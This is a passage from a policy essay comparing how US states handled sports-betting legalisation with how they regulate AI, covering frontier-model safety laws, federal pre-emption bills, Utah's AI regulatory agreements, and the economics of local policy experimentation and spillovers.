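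Some states have held out anyway. Utah bans all gambling although it borders Nevada, Wyoming, Colorado and Arizona, which have legal sports betting. In 2022 about 82% of California's voters rejected online sports betting, even though the same companies spent heavily on that campaign too. A neighbour's permission makes a ban harder to keep, but a state can keep it where opposition to the activity is firm.

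The states also didn't compete on taxes, where a race to the bottom should be easiest to see. New York takes 51% of what online sportsbooks win from their customers. Ohio doubled its rate from 10% to 20% in 2023, Illinois replaced a flat 15% with rates of up to 40% in 2024, and New Jersey, Maryland and Louisiana raised theirs in 2025. In August 2024 DraftKings announced a surcharge on winning bets in high-tax states, but dropped the plan within two weeks when its main competitor didn't follow.

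The companies had little bargaining power because they could not take their customers with them. A sportsbook needs a licence in the state where the bettor is standing, and it uses the phone's location to check. If DraftKings had left Illinois to avoid the tax, it would have lost its customers there. States raced to lift their bans because bettors could cross a border to escape them, but that competition gave companies little protection from taxes on bets placed within a state.

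### What sports betting did to household finances

Two studies compared households in states that legalised online betting at different times. *Gambling Away Stability* (2024), by Scott Baker and colleagues, used household transaction records and found that people who took up online betting saved and invested less, but did not cut back on other gambling or spending. Households already short of money also ran up more credit card debt and overdrew their accounts more often.

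Brett Hollenbeck, Poet Larsen and Davide Proserpio used credit records in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (2024) and found that average credit scores fell by about 0.3% in states that legalised sports betting in any form, and by about 1% where people could bet online. These changes are small, but the averages include people who never bet. Bankruptcies rose by between a quarter and a third where online betting was legal. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because states did not choose at random when to legalise and the pandemic fell in the middle of the period. Still, both studies found financial damage, and it would be surprising if there were none.

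Most of this damage falls on residents of the state that legalised, which fits the third premise poorly. If Revesz is right, legislatures should have taken it into account. But tax receipts arrive within months and bankruptcies take longer, so most legislatures voted before anybody had measured the harm. Some states would probably have legalised even if no neighbour had. States therefore seem to have legalised sports betting partly to compete for revenue and partly because they underestimated the harm.

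According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who thought legal sports betting was bad for society rose from 34% in 2022 to 43% in 2025. Yet no state had repealed its law by the end of 2025. A state that did would lose the revenue while its residents could still bet in a neighboring state, which is how East and West get stuck.

The SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal first introduced in 2024, would ban sports betting nationally and let a state opt in only if the US attorney general approved its programme. An approved state would have to restrict advertising, forbid deposits by credit card and make companies check whether heavy bettors could afford their losses. The bill would apply default prohibition with local opt-in to an activity that most states had already permitted when it was introduced. Congress has not passed it.

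### Sports contracts in states that never opted in

Since January 2025, people in Utah, Texas and California have been able to put money on sports without any decision by their legislatures. Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission, sells contracts on the results of games. A buyer might pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a certain team wins, and would either gain 40 cents or lose 60, much as with a bet.

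Kalshi argues that its contracts are financial derivatives and that federal derivatives law displaces state gambling law. States reply that the contracts are bets. Federal judges have ruled both ways. In April 2025 one in New Jersey temporarily stopped that state from acting against Kalshi, and in August one in Maryland refused the company the same protection.

If Kalshi is right, a state's refusal to opt in has little effect, and the conditions a state sets when it does opt in don't bind exchanges. A sportsbook in New York pays a 51% tax that an exchange selling a similar product does not. In December 2025 DraftKings and FanDuel launched prediction apps and offered sports contracts in some states where they could not take bets. In this case, a federal regulator's permission for a similar product under a different name did more to undermine state bans than anything neighbouring states had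 done.

### State AI laws start from permission

American states take the opposite approach to AI, which is legal unless a law restricts it. There is no central ban for a state to lift. States have been adding limits, so a race to the bottom would mean weakening those limits, or not passing new ones, for fear of losing companies.

States have many limits on AI that they could weaken. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, but that they had retreated from broader bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them as too hard on the industry.

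Colorado had the broadest law. Its 2024 AI Act told companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations about its impact on the industry and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and so did the Justice Department.

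Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI Act on 14 May, before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). In early October, Mills reported that enforcement was on hold following xAI's lawsuit and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on proposed rules (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

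Colorado's new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Both may be accurate, but a company that no longer has to test its hiring software for bias has a lighter duty than before.

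Other states that considered Colorado's approach narrowed or rejected it. Texas legislators started with a bill much like Colorado's but in 2025 passed a far narrower one. It forbids a few harmful uses, such as building an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully, and lets companies test products for up to 36 months under relaxed rules. (Utah makes similar testing agreements.) Virginia's legislature passed a bill modeled on Colorado's law in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, arguing that the state would lose jobs and investment.

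Youngkin's veto fits the race-to-the-bottom argument. Colorado's decision to weaken its law is harder to classify, because Polis had doubts from the beginning, companies objected to the cost, and by the spring of 2026 the state was also defending itself against the federal government. Competition with Texas may have played a part, but Colorado might have weakened the law without it.

### Laws for the most advanced models

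In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

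New York started out stricter than California. The RAISE Act its legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $30 million and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down to a law close to California's SB 53, with a maximum fine of $3 million. The final version is still stricter than SB 53 in places. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), which compares the two laws with Illinois's SB 315, New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, while California allows up to $1 million per violation.

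Illinois then went further than California and New York. According to ABC News, its legislators borrowed from both states' laws and added an independent audit of whether each developer follows its own policies. The bill passed almost unanimously. California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with AI companies, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

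These three states have copied one another's laws and mostly made them stricter, although New York's legislature had to give up its original version in the process. The California effect explains this fairly well. California is too large a market to leave, and a developer can't easily train a different model for each state. A company that has already written a safety plan for California can send much the same document to New York, so complying with the second law takes little extra work. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for New York's law while asking Congress for a national one.

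The laws also require so little that companies could easily agree to them. The two bills that might have forced a company to delay or withhold a model, SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE, did not become law in that form. States have converged on requiring companies to publish plans and report incidents, which is much more than having no rules, though some of their legislators wanted far stricter ones.

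### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois also has something much closer to a ban. An August 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy by AI, and bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place. Therapists can still use it for paperwork. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law two months earlier.

Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, responded by blocking users in Illinois. It urged people who tried to download the app there to complain to their legislators, and pointed out that general chatbots remained available. The complaint was reasonable, since people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about personal problems such as a divorce. But Illinois lost only access to one product, as its legislators had intended. The company did not have to move, and the state lost no jobs to a more permissive one.

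### Did companies leave?

There is little evidence that AI companies have left a state because of its AI law. The data company Palantir announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Colorado's original law was still due to take effect at the time, but Palantir did not name it as the reason. OpenAI's warning about SB 1047 was never tested, because Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Trahan points out that many of the world's leading AI companies are still in California.

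That is weaker evidence than it seems, because California has the engineers, investors and universities that AI companies want to be near, and publishing a safety plan is a small burden by comparison. A state with less to offer might lose companies over the same law, and a much harsher law might drive some out of California. A threat to leave can also sway lawmakers even if no company moves. OpenAI's warning may have influenced Newsom's veto in this way, though he gave other reasons for it.

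Moving would often be pointless anyway. New York's law covers models that a company deploys in New York, wherever it trained them, so a developer in Austin that deploys a model in New York has the same duties as one in Manhattan. Such a law applies based on where the customers are, as New York's tax on sports bets does.

Data centres fit the race-to-the-bottom premises better than AI models do. A company can choose among dozens of sites, the host county collects property tax, and electricity customers across a region may pay for the extra demand. States have competed for data centres with tax breaks. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each giving up more than $100 million a year in tax revenue.

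Voters have begun to stop this race. According to Trahan, people in ten states voted on more than 40 local measures about data centres in November 2026 and chose limits in all but one. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American capacity. Voters notice their electricity bills and construction noise, which may be why the race met resistance sooner than sports betting did.

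### Washington tries to stop the states

The AI industry has responded to state AI laws mainly by asking Congress to preempt them. Its lobbyists would have little reason to do this if they expected states to compete by loosening their rules, so they evidently expect states to keep adding limits.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict AI models and systems but let them keep laws that help the industry. This is close to the reverse of default prohibition with local opt-in, because the federal government would have permitted an activity everywhere and no state could have forbidden it. A late compromise would have cut the term to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the whole provision.

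Republicans tried again that autumn to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). According to Trahan, the White House wanted the ban in a defence bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

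An executive order can deter state legislators from passing laws, though it can't repeal them. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back on AI bills that year. The same threat did not deter Illinois. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous and missed the deadline, so states could not be sure whether their own laws were targets. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal rules. Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal singled out, as Sequeira noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

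In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have turned much of the California, New York and Illinois laws into national rules. In return, it would have pre-empted state regulation of AI model development for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

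The line between development and use is hard to draw. A rule that a chatbot must tell users it isn't human concerns use, but a rule that it must not encourage self-harm may force the company to change how it trains the model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects courts to struggle with such laws. The draft would also have ended at least one state law without replacing it, California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explains that the draft would reserve transparency duties for the largest developers to spare start-ups and open-source projects.

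Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption after seven weeks of comments and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Despite the word "new", the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names three existing laws, SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, as the kind of law the clause targets. The narrowing persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

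| Proposal | State laws it would displace | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| Executive order of December 2025 | None directly, but it threatens lawsuits and loss of grants | In force; states kept legislating |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | The sponsors reworked its safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
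| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Trahan is revising it |
| Trahan's outline of November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Congress has yet to vote on it |

### The argument about a patchwork

Companies say that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive to follow and might contradict one another. A large developer can hire lawyers for each state, but a small one may not be able to. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding such a patchwork as one aim of the FRONTIER Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's argument that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy. White House officials also warn that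 state rules could help China catch up.

The states reply that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. On 16 June 2026 more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to take pre-emption out of the June draft (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). They argued that a freeze would keep them from acting while the technology was changing quickly. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter AI rules, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current minimum in state law into the most that any state could require.

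For the most advanced models, the patchwork is so far mostly hypothetical. The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough that a company can comply with all three by following whichever provisions are strictest. It can report every incident within 72 hours, or sooner in an emergency, and commission the audit that Illinois requires. Compliance would cost more if states imposed conflicting requirements, but these three laws don't conflict.

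Following the strictest provision creates a different problem, which the industry has better grounds to complain about. If a developer sells one model nationwide, the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone. Texans can't vote in Illinois, but the audit Illinois requires will also cover the model they use. Some Texans will welcome this spillover, but others might object to it for reasons similar to those for objecting to Oregon's cannabis shops supplying Idaho.

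The complaint is weaker against laws that regulate how AI is used. Illinois can ban AI therapy for people in Illinois and leave Texans free to try it. The therapy app Ash, for example, blocked users in Illinois but stayed available in other states.

### After the midterms

Three days after the November 2026 election, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trump said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). He gave no details, but this sounds like an invitation to states to compete for the industry.

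Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees a chance for light federal rules that the president could sign. Hashim expects a tougher law than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower pre-emption, partly because Republicans now have less reason to follow Trump. In September, three senators were already negotiating a bill that would override state laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

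On 19 November Trahan proposed what she calls floor pre-emption. Federal law would set a minimum standard, overriding state laws that protected people less and leaving in place those that protected them more. States could not compete by loosening their rules below the federal level, but Illinois could still add its audits and California could copy them. Companies that want one national rule would not get it, since the strictest large state could still set the terms for everyone.

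Someone would also have to decide which law protects people more, which Broadband Breakfast lists as an open question. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, while the federal law allowed 15 days but required annual outside audits. A court would have to decide whether faster reports protect people more than audits do, and a developer might wait years to learn which law it had to follow.

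## Do governments learn from local exceptions?

In New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann (1932), Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known argument for letting states adopt different laws. He wrote that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A year later, he complained that states were racing to loosen their company laws.

The experiment Brandeis defended was itself close to a default prohibition. Oklahoma had banned anyone from making and selling ice without a licence, and applicants had to prove that their area needed more ice. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down over his dissent. The majority answered that a state can't rescue an arbitrary law by calling it experimental, because there are some liberties it may not suspend for an experiment. That answer is still relevant to live facial recognition, since a trial in a public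 square scans thousands of people who never agreed to take part.

For a local exception to teach other governments anything, four conditions have to hold:

- Subunits try different things.
- Somebody measures the outcomes.
- The results carry over to other places.
- Other governments act on them.

### Why a state may prefer to wait

Suppose two identical states are each considering a trial that costs $30 million and has an even chance of success. A successful policy is worth $100 million to each state that adopts it. A state on its own should run the trial, because its expected net gain is $20 million.

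The state does better by waiting if its neighbour is already running a trial. Waiting gives it an even chance of copying a success for free, which is worth $50 million. Running a second trial would raise the chance that at least one works to 75%, but after paying for it the state could expect only $45 million. Neither state wants to run the second trial, even though together they could expect to gain $90 million from two trials and only $70 million from one.

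Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, applied this free-rider problem to politicians seeking reelection. Clowney, in *Property in Law*, adds that the state that goes first suffers all the consequences of a failure, while its rivals can copy a success without repeating the early mistakes. The benefits may also arrive after the next election. He concedes that little data supports the theory, because nobody can count experiments that never took place.

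Free-riding is a weaker objection to local opt-in when the activity brings in money. States did not wait for one another's results before legalising sports betting. Free-riding is more likely to affect measurement, because one state pays for a careful study that all the others can read for free.

Free-riding may also have a benefit. Strumpf's *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) points out that when there are several policies to try, a government learns more by trying a different one than by repeating its neighbour's trial. Local governments may therefore test a wider range of policies than a central government that can try only one at a time.

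Callander and Harstad are less optimistic about that variety in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015). In their model, policies are points on a line, and two districts want somewhat different ones. Each district picks a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial of it. After seeing both results, each adopts one of the two policies. A district gains less from copying its neighbour's policy the further that policy is from the one it wants.

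The two districts would do best together if both tested policies near the middle, so that each could use the other's success. But a district that does this makes it easy for its neighbour to skip its own trial. Each therefore picks a policy that the other would dislike, even if it has to give up some of what it wants. Similar districts push their policies furthest apart, because they would otherwise be the most tempted to copy each other.

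Callander and Harstad's remedy is for a central authority to let the two districts experiment and later impose one policy on both. Each district then wants its own version to win, which gives it a reason to run a trial and can lead it to choose a policy closer to what the other district prefers. The drawback is that one district may end up with a policy it likes less. Stanford GSB (2015) gives the 2010 federal health reform as an example, which borrowed from a scheme Massachusetts adopted under Governor Mitt Romney. In their model, everyone can see whether a trial succeeded, but governments often disagree about this.

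### Does a ban prevent the evidence?

Critics of bans think the damage to learning starts earlier, with the ban itself. *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) argues that bans and moratoria on police facial recognition prevent governments from gathering the evidence they need to regulate it well. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University of London, points out that the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition to arrest more than 900 wanted people in one year. British police have also had two independent audits of whether the software treats different groups equally. He says police could not have gained this experience under a ban.

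He is right that a ban with no exceptions prevents governments from getting evidence from real police work, though police could still measure error rates on volunteers in a closed building. A local opt-in avoids this problem, and it can produce better evidence than general permission because only some places use the technology. We can't tell from the 900 arrests, or from the 155 at Prague airport, how many of those people police would have caught anyway. A comparison with similar places without cameras could help to estimate that.

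That comparison requires people to use the technology and record the results. Virginia let every local police department use facial recognition, but hardly any did, so the state learned little about how well it worked. The AI Act's annual reports will give the number of requests and approvals, but the Act doesn't itself require a count of false matches or of people found, so the reports won't show whether long Czech permits work better than short Italian ones.

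Governments can also measure the wrong thing. Congress limited the 2014 hemp opt-in to research, but it seems to have learned little from the pilots about the intoxicating sweets that appeared after full legalisation.

### Chinese trials in favourable places

China has tested policies locally on a larger scale than almost any other country. A ministry usually tries a policy in a few provinces or cities before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to catalogue 633 such experiments between 1980 and 2020, started by 98 central ministries and commissions.

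A comparison of participating and non-participating places showed that more than 80% of the experiments took place in areas that were better off than average. Nearly half of this bias came from officials' own interests. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers' personal connections affected which places they chose.

Local governments also tried harder than usual during a trial, spending almost 5% more on the policy area. This increase disappeared when the policy went national. A trial therefore showed what the policy could do in a prosperous city with an ambitious leader and extra money.

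Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully allow for all this. Ministries were more likely to extend a policy to the whole country if its trial cities had windfalls from land sales, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After a national rollout, places that resembled the trial sites benefited substantially more than others. Failures were also hard to see, because ministries rarely cancelled a policy openly and usually stopped expanding it instead.

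A local opt-in is biased in a similar way, because the places that expect to do well volunteer first. Results from Prague airport, for example, would be weak evidence about cameras in a town square.

### Do states copy their neighbours or their party?

Even good evidence is useful only if other governments act on it. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied how 602 state policies spread between the 1950s and 2020. For each state that hadn't yet adopted a policy, they checked year by year whether the most similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. They measured similarity by distance, by population and economy, by presidential vote, and by which party controlled the state government.

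Suppose 16 states have a certain law. If five of them are among the 15 states closest to Ohio, about as many as chance would produce, Ohio's distance score is near 0. If ten are, its score is near the maximum of 1. In the 1970s, a state with a distance score of 1 had about 43% higher odds of adopting a law in a given year than a state with a score of 0. The difference was only about 11% for scores based on similarity in presidential vote.

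By the 2010s, the difference was about 52% for distance but had risen to about 62% for presidential vote. Party control was the strongest predictor. In states where one party held the governorship and both legislative chambers, a score of 1 for adoption by states under the same party was associated with about 90% higher odds of adoption.

Voters in those states might want the same things, so DellaVigna and Kim added surveys of public opinion and data on migration between states to their analysis. This weakened the effect of distance but left the effect of party control almost unchanged. They also found that, since 1990, when one party has taken full control of a divided state government, the state has become about two percentage points more likely to adopt a policy that leans towards that party, compared with one that leans the other way. They found no such effect before 1990.

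The expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how people can lose out from this. The federal government offered to pay the full cost for newly eligible people at first, and 90% later. Republican-voting states either accepted later than others or refused, although a larger share of their residents stood to benefit.

This doesn't prove that states ignore evidence. When neighbouring states adopt the same policy, they may be learning, competing or responding to similar problems, and DellaVigna and Kim say these are difficult to tell apart. They came closest to a direct test by sorting policies that economists had studied into effective and ineffective ones. Party had become more important to the adoption of both kinds. But economists often publish their results years after most states have decided, so legislators may have had no evidence to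 follow.

State AI laws partly fit the party pattern. California, New York and Illinois, which are far apart but all run by Democrats, have copied one another's laws on the most advanced models. Programmes that let companies test products under relaxed rules have spread across party lines. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, lists Texas (Republican government), Arizona (divided) and Delaware (Democratic) among the states that have them.

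### Utah's agreements with AI companies

In March 2024, Utah passed a law creating an AI policy office and a "learning laboratory" to study AI and possible rules for it, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*. The office can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with a company, which temporarily changes how a particular state rule applies to the company's product. These agreements aren't local opt-in, because they give permission to a company rather than a place, but their design raises the same questions about evidence.

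The company must obey every other law. It also accepts limits on how far it can expand, keeps agreed safeguards and tells users what they are dealing with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy audits the company while the agreement lasts.

| Company | Date | What it is testing |
|---|---|---|
| ElizaChat | December 2024 | A mental health app for teenagers in participating school districts |
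| Dentacor | May 2025 | AI that helps to diagnose certain dental conditions |
| Doctronic | January 2026 | AI that renews prescriptions without a doctor |
| Legion, Nolla and August AI | By October 2026 | Clinical AI; the pilots announced that month covered prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth |

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have also signed up.

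The terms vary with the risk. ElizaChat must pass severe cases to a trusted adult, and if its app has conversations that legally require a licensed therapist, it has 30 days to fix the problem (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*). Doctronic may not renew controlled substances or high-risk medicines. According to press reports from January 2026, doctors would check its first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software handled that class alone.

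The Doctronic pilot tracks how promptly patients get their refills, whether they take their medication, and safety, satisfaction, access, workflow and cost. The state has promised to publish the findings (TechBuzz News, 2026). These measures are sensible, but the results need to be compared with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor. People who ask an app for a refill may be healthier or better organised than those who wait for an appointment, in which case they would have fewer problems even if the app made no difference.

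By July, Utah's medical board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state instead expanded the programme in October and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Their independence is useful because the state office running the trials is meant to foster innovation as well as protect the public, so, like an ambitious Chinese mayor, it has a reason to want its trials to succeed. But the evaluators arrived nine months after the state announced the Doctronic agreement, which is late to start planning a comparison.

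Since 2024, Utah has made, or is trying to make, three changes to its law that could count as learning. The rules it passed for mental health chatbots in March 2025 require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, and they restrict the sale of users' health data. The ElizaChat agreement was less than four months old at the time, so results from schools are very unlikely to have shaped those rules. The office's own research on mental health apps is a more likely influence.

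In 2026 the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 320* amended the programme to add agreements that only clarify how an existing law applies to AI. This suggests that some companies needed to know how the law applied to them more than they needed an exemption from it.

The third change is a draft law on clinical AI, which the office and a state representative published on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 session (Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026)). It distinguishes between systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act first under an approved protocol, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". Review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it. The company would be held responsible as a healthcare provider and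 could face malpractice claims.

The pilots probably helped officials learn how to write the draft rule, because each agreement required them to decide what a human would check. But when Utah published the draft, it had limited data on whether AI renewals are as safe as a doctor's, with at most eleven months from Doctronic and about seven weeks from the pilots it announced in October.

The EU's AI Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, but companies in them mainly get supervision and advice while developing an AI system. Regulators won't fine a company for breaching the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith, but all of the Act's bans still apply.

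### A minimal evaluation plan

Suppose twelve cities want to opt in to live facial recognition to find missing people. The central government could learn a lot from them if it settled five things before any city turned on the cameras.

For a year before the trial, each city should record how many people go missing, how quickly police find them and how many hours officers spend looking, so that there is a baseline for comparison. That baseline would be hard to reconstruct for Prague, where the scanning began years before the police had to justify it to a court.

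All twelve cities then need to record the same measures in the same way, including embarrassing ones such as false matches and people officers stopped by mistake. Cities still waiting to start need to keep records too, because without them there is no comparison group.

The centre should draw lots to decide which six cities start in the first year and which six in the second. Since all twelve wanted the cameras, enthusiasm can't explain a difference between the two groups. Mexico did something similar with Progresa, which paid poor families to keep their children in school. It began payments in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 about a year and a half later.

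Suppose the share of missing people whom police find within two days rises from 60% to 70% in the first six cities, and from 60% to 66% in the six that are waiting. The waiting cities improved by 6 percentage points without the cameras, so the best estimate of the cameras' effect is the other 4 points. With only twelve cities, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, so the centre should say in advance how large a difference would persuade it. The result also applies only to cities that wanted the cameras.

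An independent body should publish the figures on a fixed date, whatever they show, so that a failed trial can't go unreported. The centre should also decide by a set date whether to end the opt-in, extend it or apply one rule everywhere, and the permission should lapse if it doesn't decide. Callander and Harstad's model suggests that the prospect of a common rule could encourage useful trials. Hooper Lundy reports that the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025, would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. By then a company and its customers may depend on the waiver, which would make ending it much harder.

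The main objection is that six cities have to wait a year for cameras that might save lives. The wait is easier to defend while nobody knows whether the cameras help. The plan should let the central government stop the comparison early if the first results are very good or very bad.

### Why this doesn't work for rare catastrophes

A local trial can measure only harms that happen often enough to show up during the trial. Suppose permitting a certain AI use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per state per year. If ten states permit it for five years, the chance that no catastrophe occurs in those 50 state-years is 0.999 to the power of 50, or about 95%.

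The other states see a perfect record and permit the use too. Over the next twenty years, the fifty states accumulate 1,000 state-years of use, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. A harmless use would have produced the same perfect record in the trial, so the states could not have learned from it that this use was dangerous.

Statisticians use a rule of thumb that a run of trials with no accident gives 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. Fifty state-years without an accident therefore rule out only risks above roughly 6% a year. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 state-years without an accident, or sixty years with all fifty states taking part. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant that long, because the systems and the people misusing them keep changing.

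People can learn from near misses if they understand how a small failure turns into a large one. Airlines learn from minor faults because engineers know which ones could bring down an aircraft. Where nobody knows this, a government has to rely on testing the system before deployment and working out how it could fail.

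## Which AI uses can be left to local choice

A state can misjudge an AI use because the catastrophe the use could cause is too rare to show up in a trial. It can also judge the harm correctly and permit the use anyway, because most of the harm falls on people elsewhere. A central authority needs a rough idea of where the harm will fall and how far one government's mistake can spread before it offers an opt-in.

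### A test for containment

Suppose a subunit gains b from permitting an AI use that causes total harm h, and a share s of that harm falls on its own residents. A government that cares only about its own residents permits the use when b is greater than s × h. All the subunits together gain only when b is greater than h.

A use with a benefit of 4 and a harm of 10 leaves everyone together worse off. If s is 0.9, the subunit would suffer 9 of the harm for a gain of 4, so it keeps the ban. If s is 0.1, it would suffer only 1, so it permits the use for a net gain of 3, while the other subunits lose 9. The subunit permits the use when s is below b divided by h, which here is 0.4.

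Benefits can cross borders too. Suppose face scanning at a railway station produces 12 units of benefit and 10 of harm. Half the benefit goes to other places, because some of the people police catch at the station would have offended elsewhere, but 9 units of the harm fall locally. The subunit compares a gain of 6 with a harm of 9 and keeps the ban, although lifting it would produce a net gain of 2 overall.

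Nobody can measure b and h precisely for most AI uses. Estimating s is often easier because it mainly requires knowing who gets hurt and where they live.

### Oates's decentralisation theorem

The economist Wallace Oates made the general case for local choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem is about public goods, such as parks. If a central government can't provide the good more cheaply and the good's effects don't cross borders, letting each place choose its own amount is at least as good as giving every place the same amount. The gain comes from people in different places wanting different things.

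The same reasoning applies to bans. Suppose an AI use is worth 4 to one state, 8 to a second and 12 to a third, and causes 9 of harm for each state that permits it. If all the harm stays within the state that permits the use, only the third state permits it, for a total gain of 3. A uniform ban would gain nothing, and permission everywhere would lose 3, so local choice is best. Now suppose 60% of the harm each state causes falls on the other two. Each state then bears only 3.6 of the harm it causes, so all three permit the use and together lose 3, which is worse than a uniform ban.

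In *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, a survey of later work on this trade-off, Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) cite a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local choice is better unless spillovers are strong. In a few other models, local governments deal with spillovers themselves, for instance by paying one another, but Agrawal and colleagues think these are probably exceptions. Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”*, adds that stronger spillovers don't always increase the advantage of central choice. So the theorem is a good starting point, but it doesn't give an exact value of s at which a central authority should take over.

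### One permission can be enough

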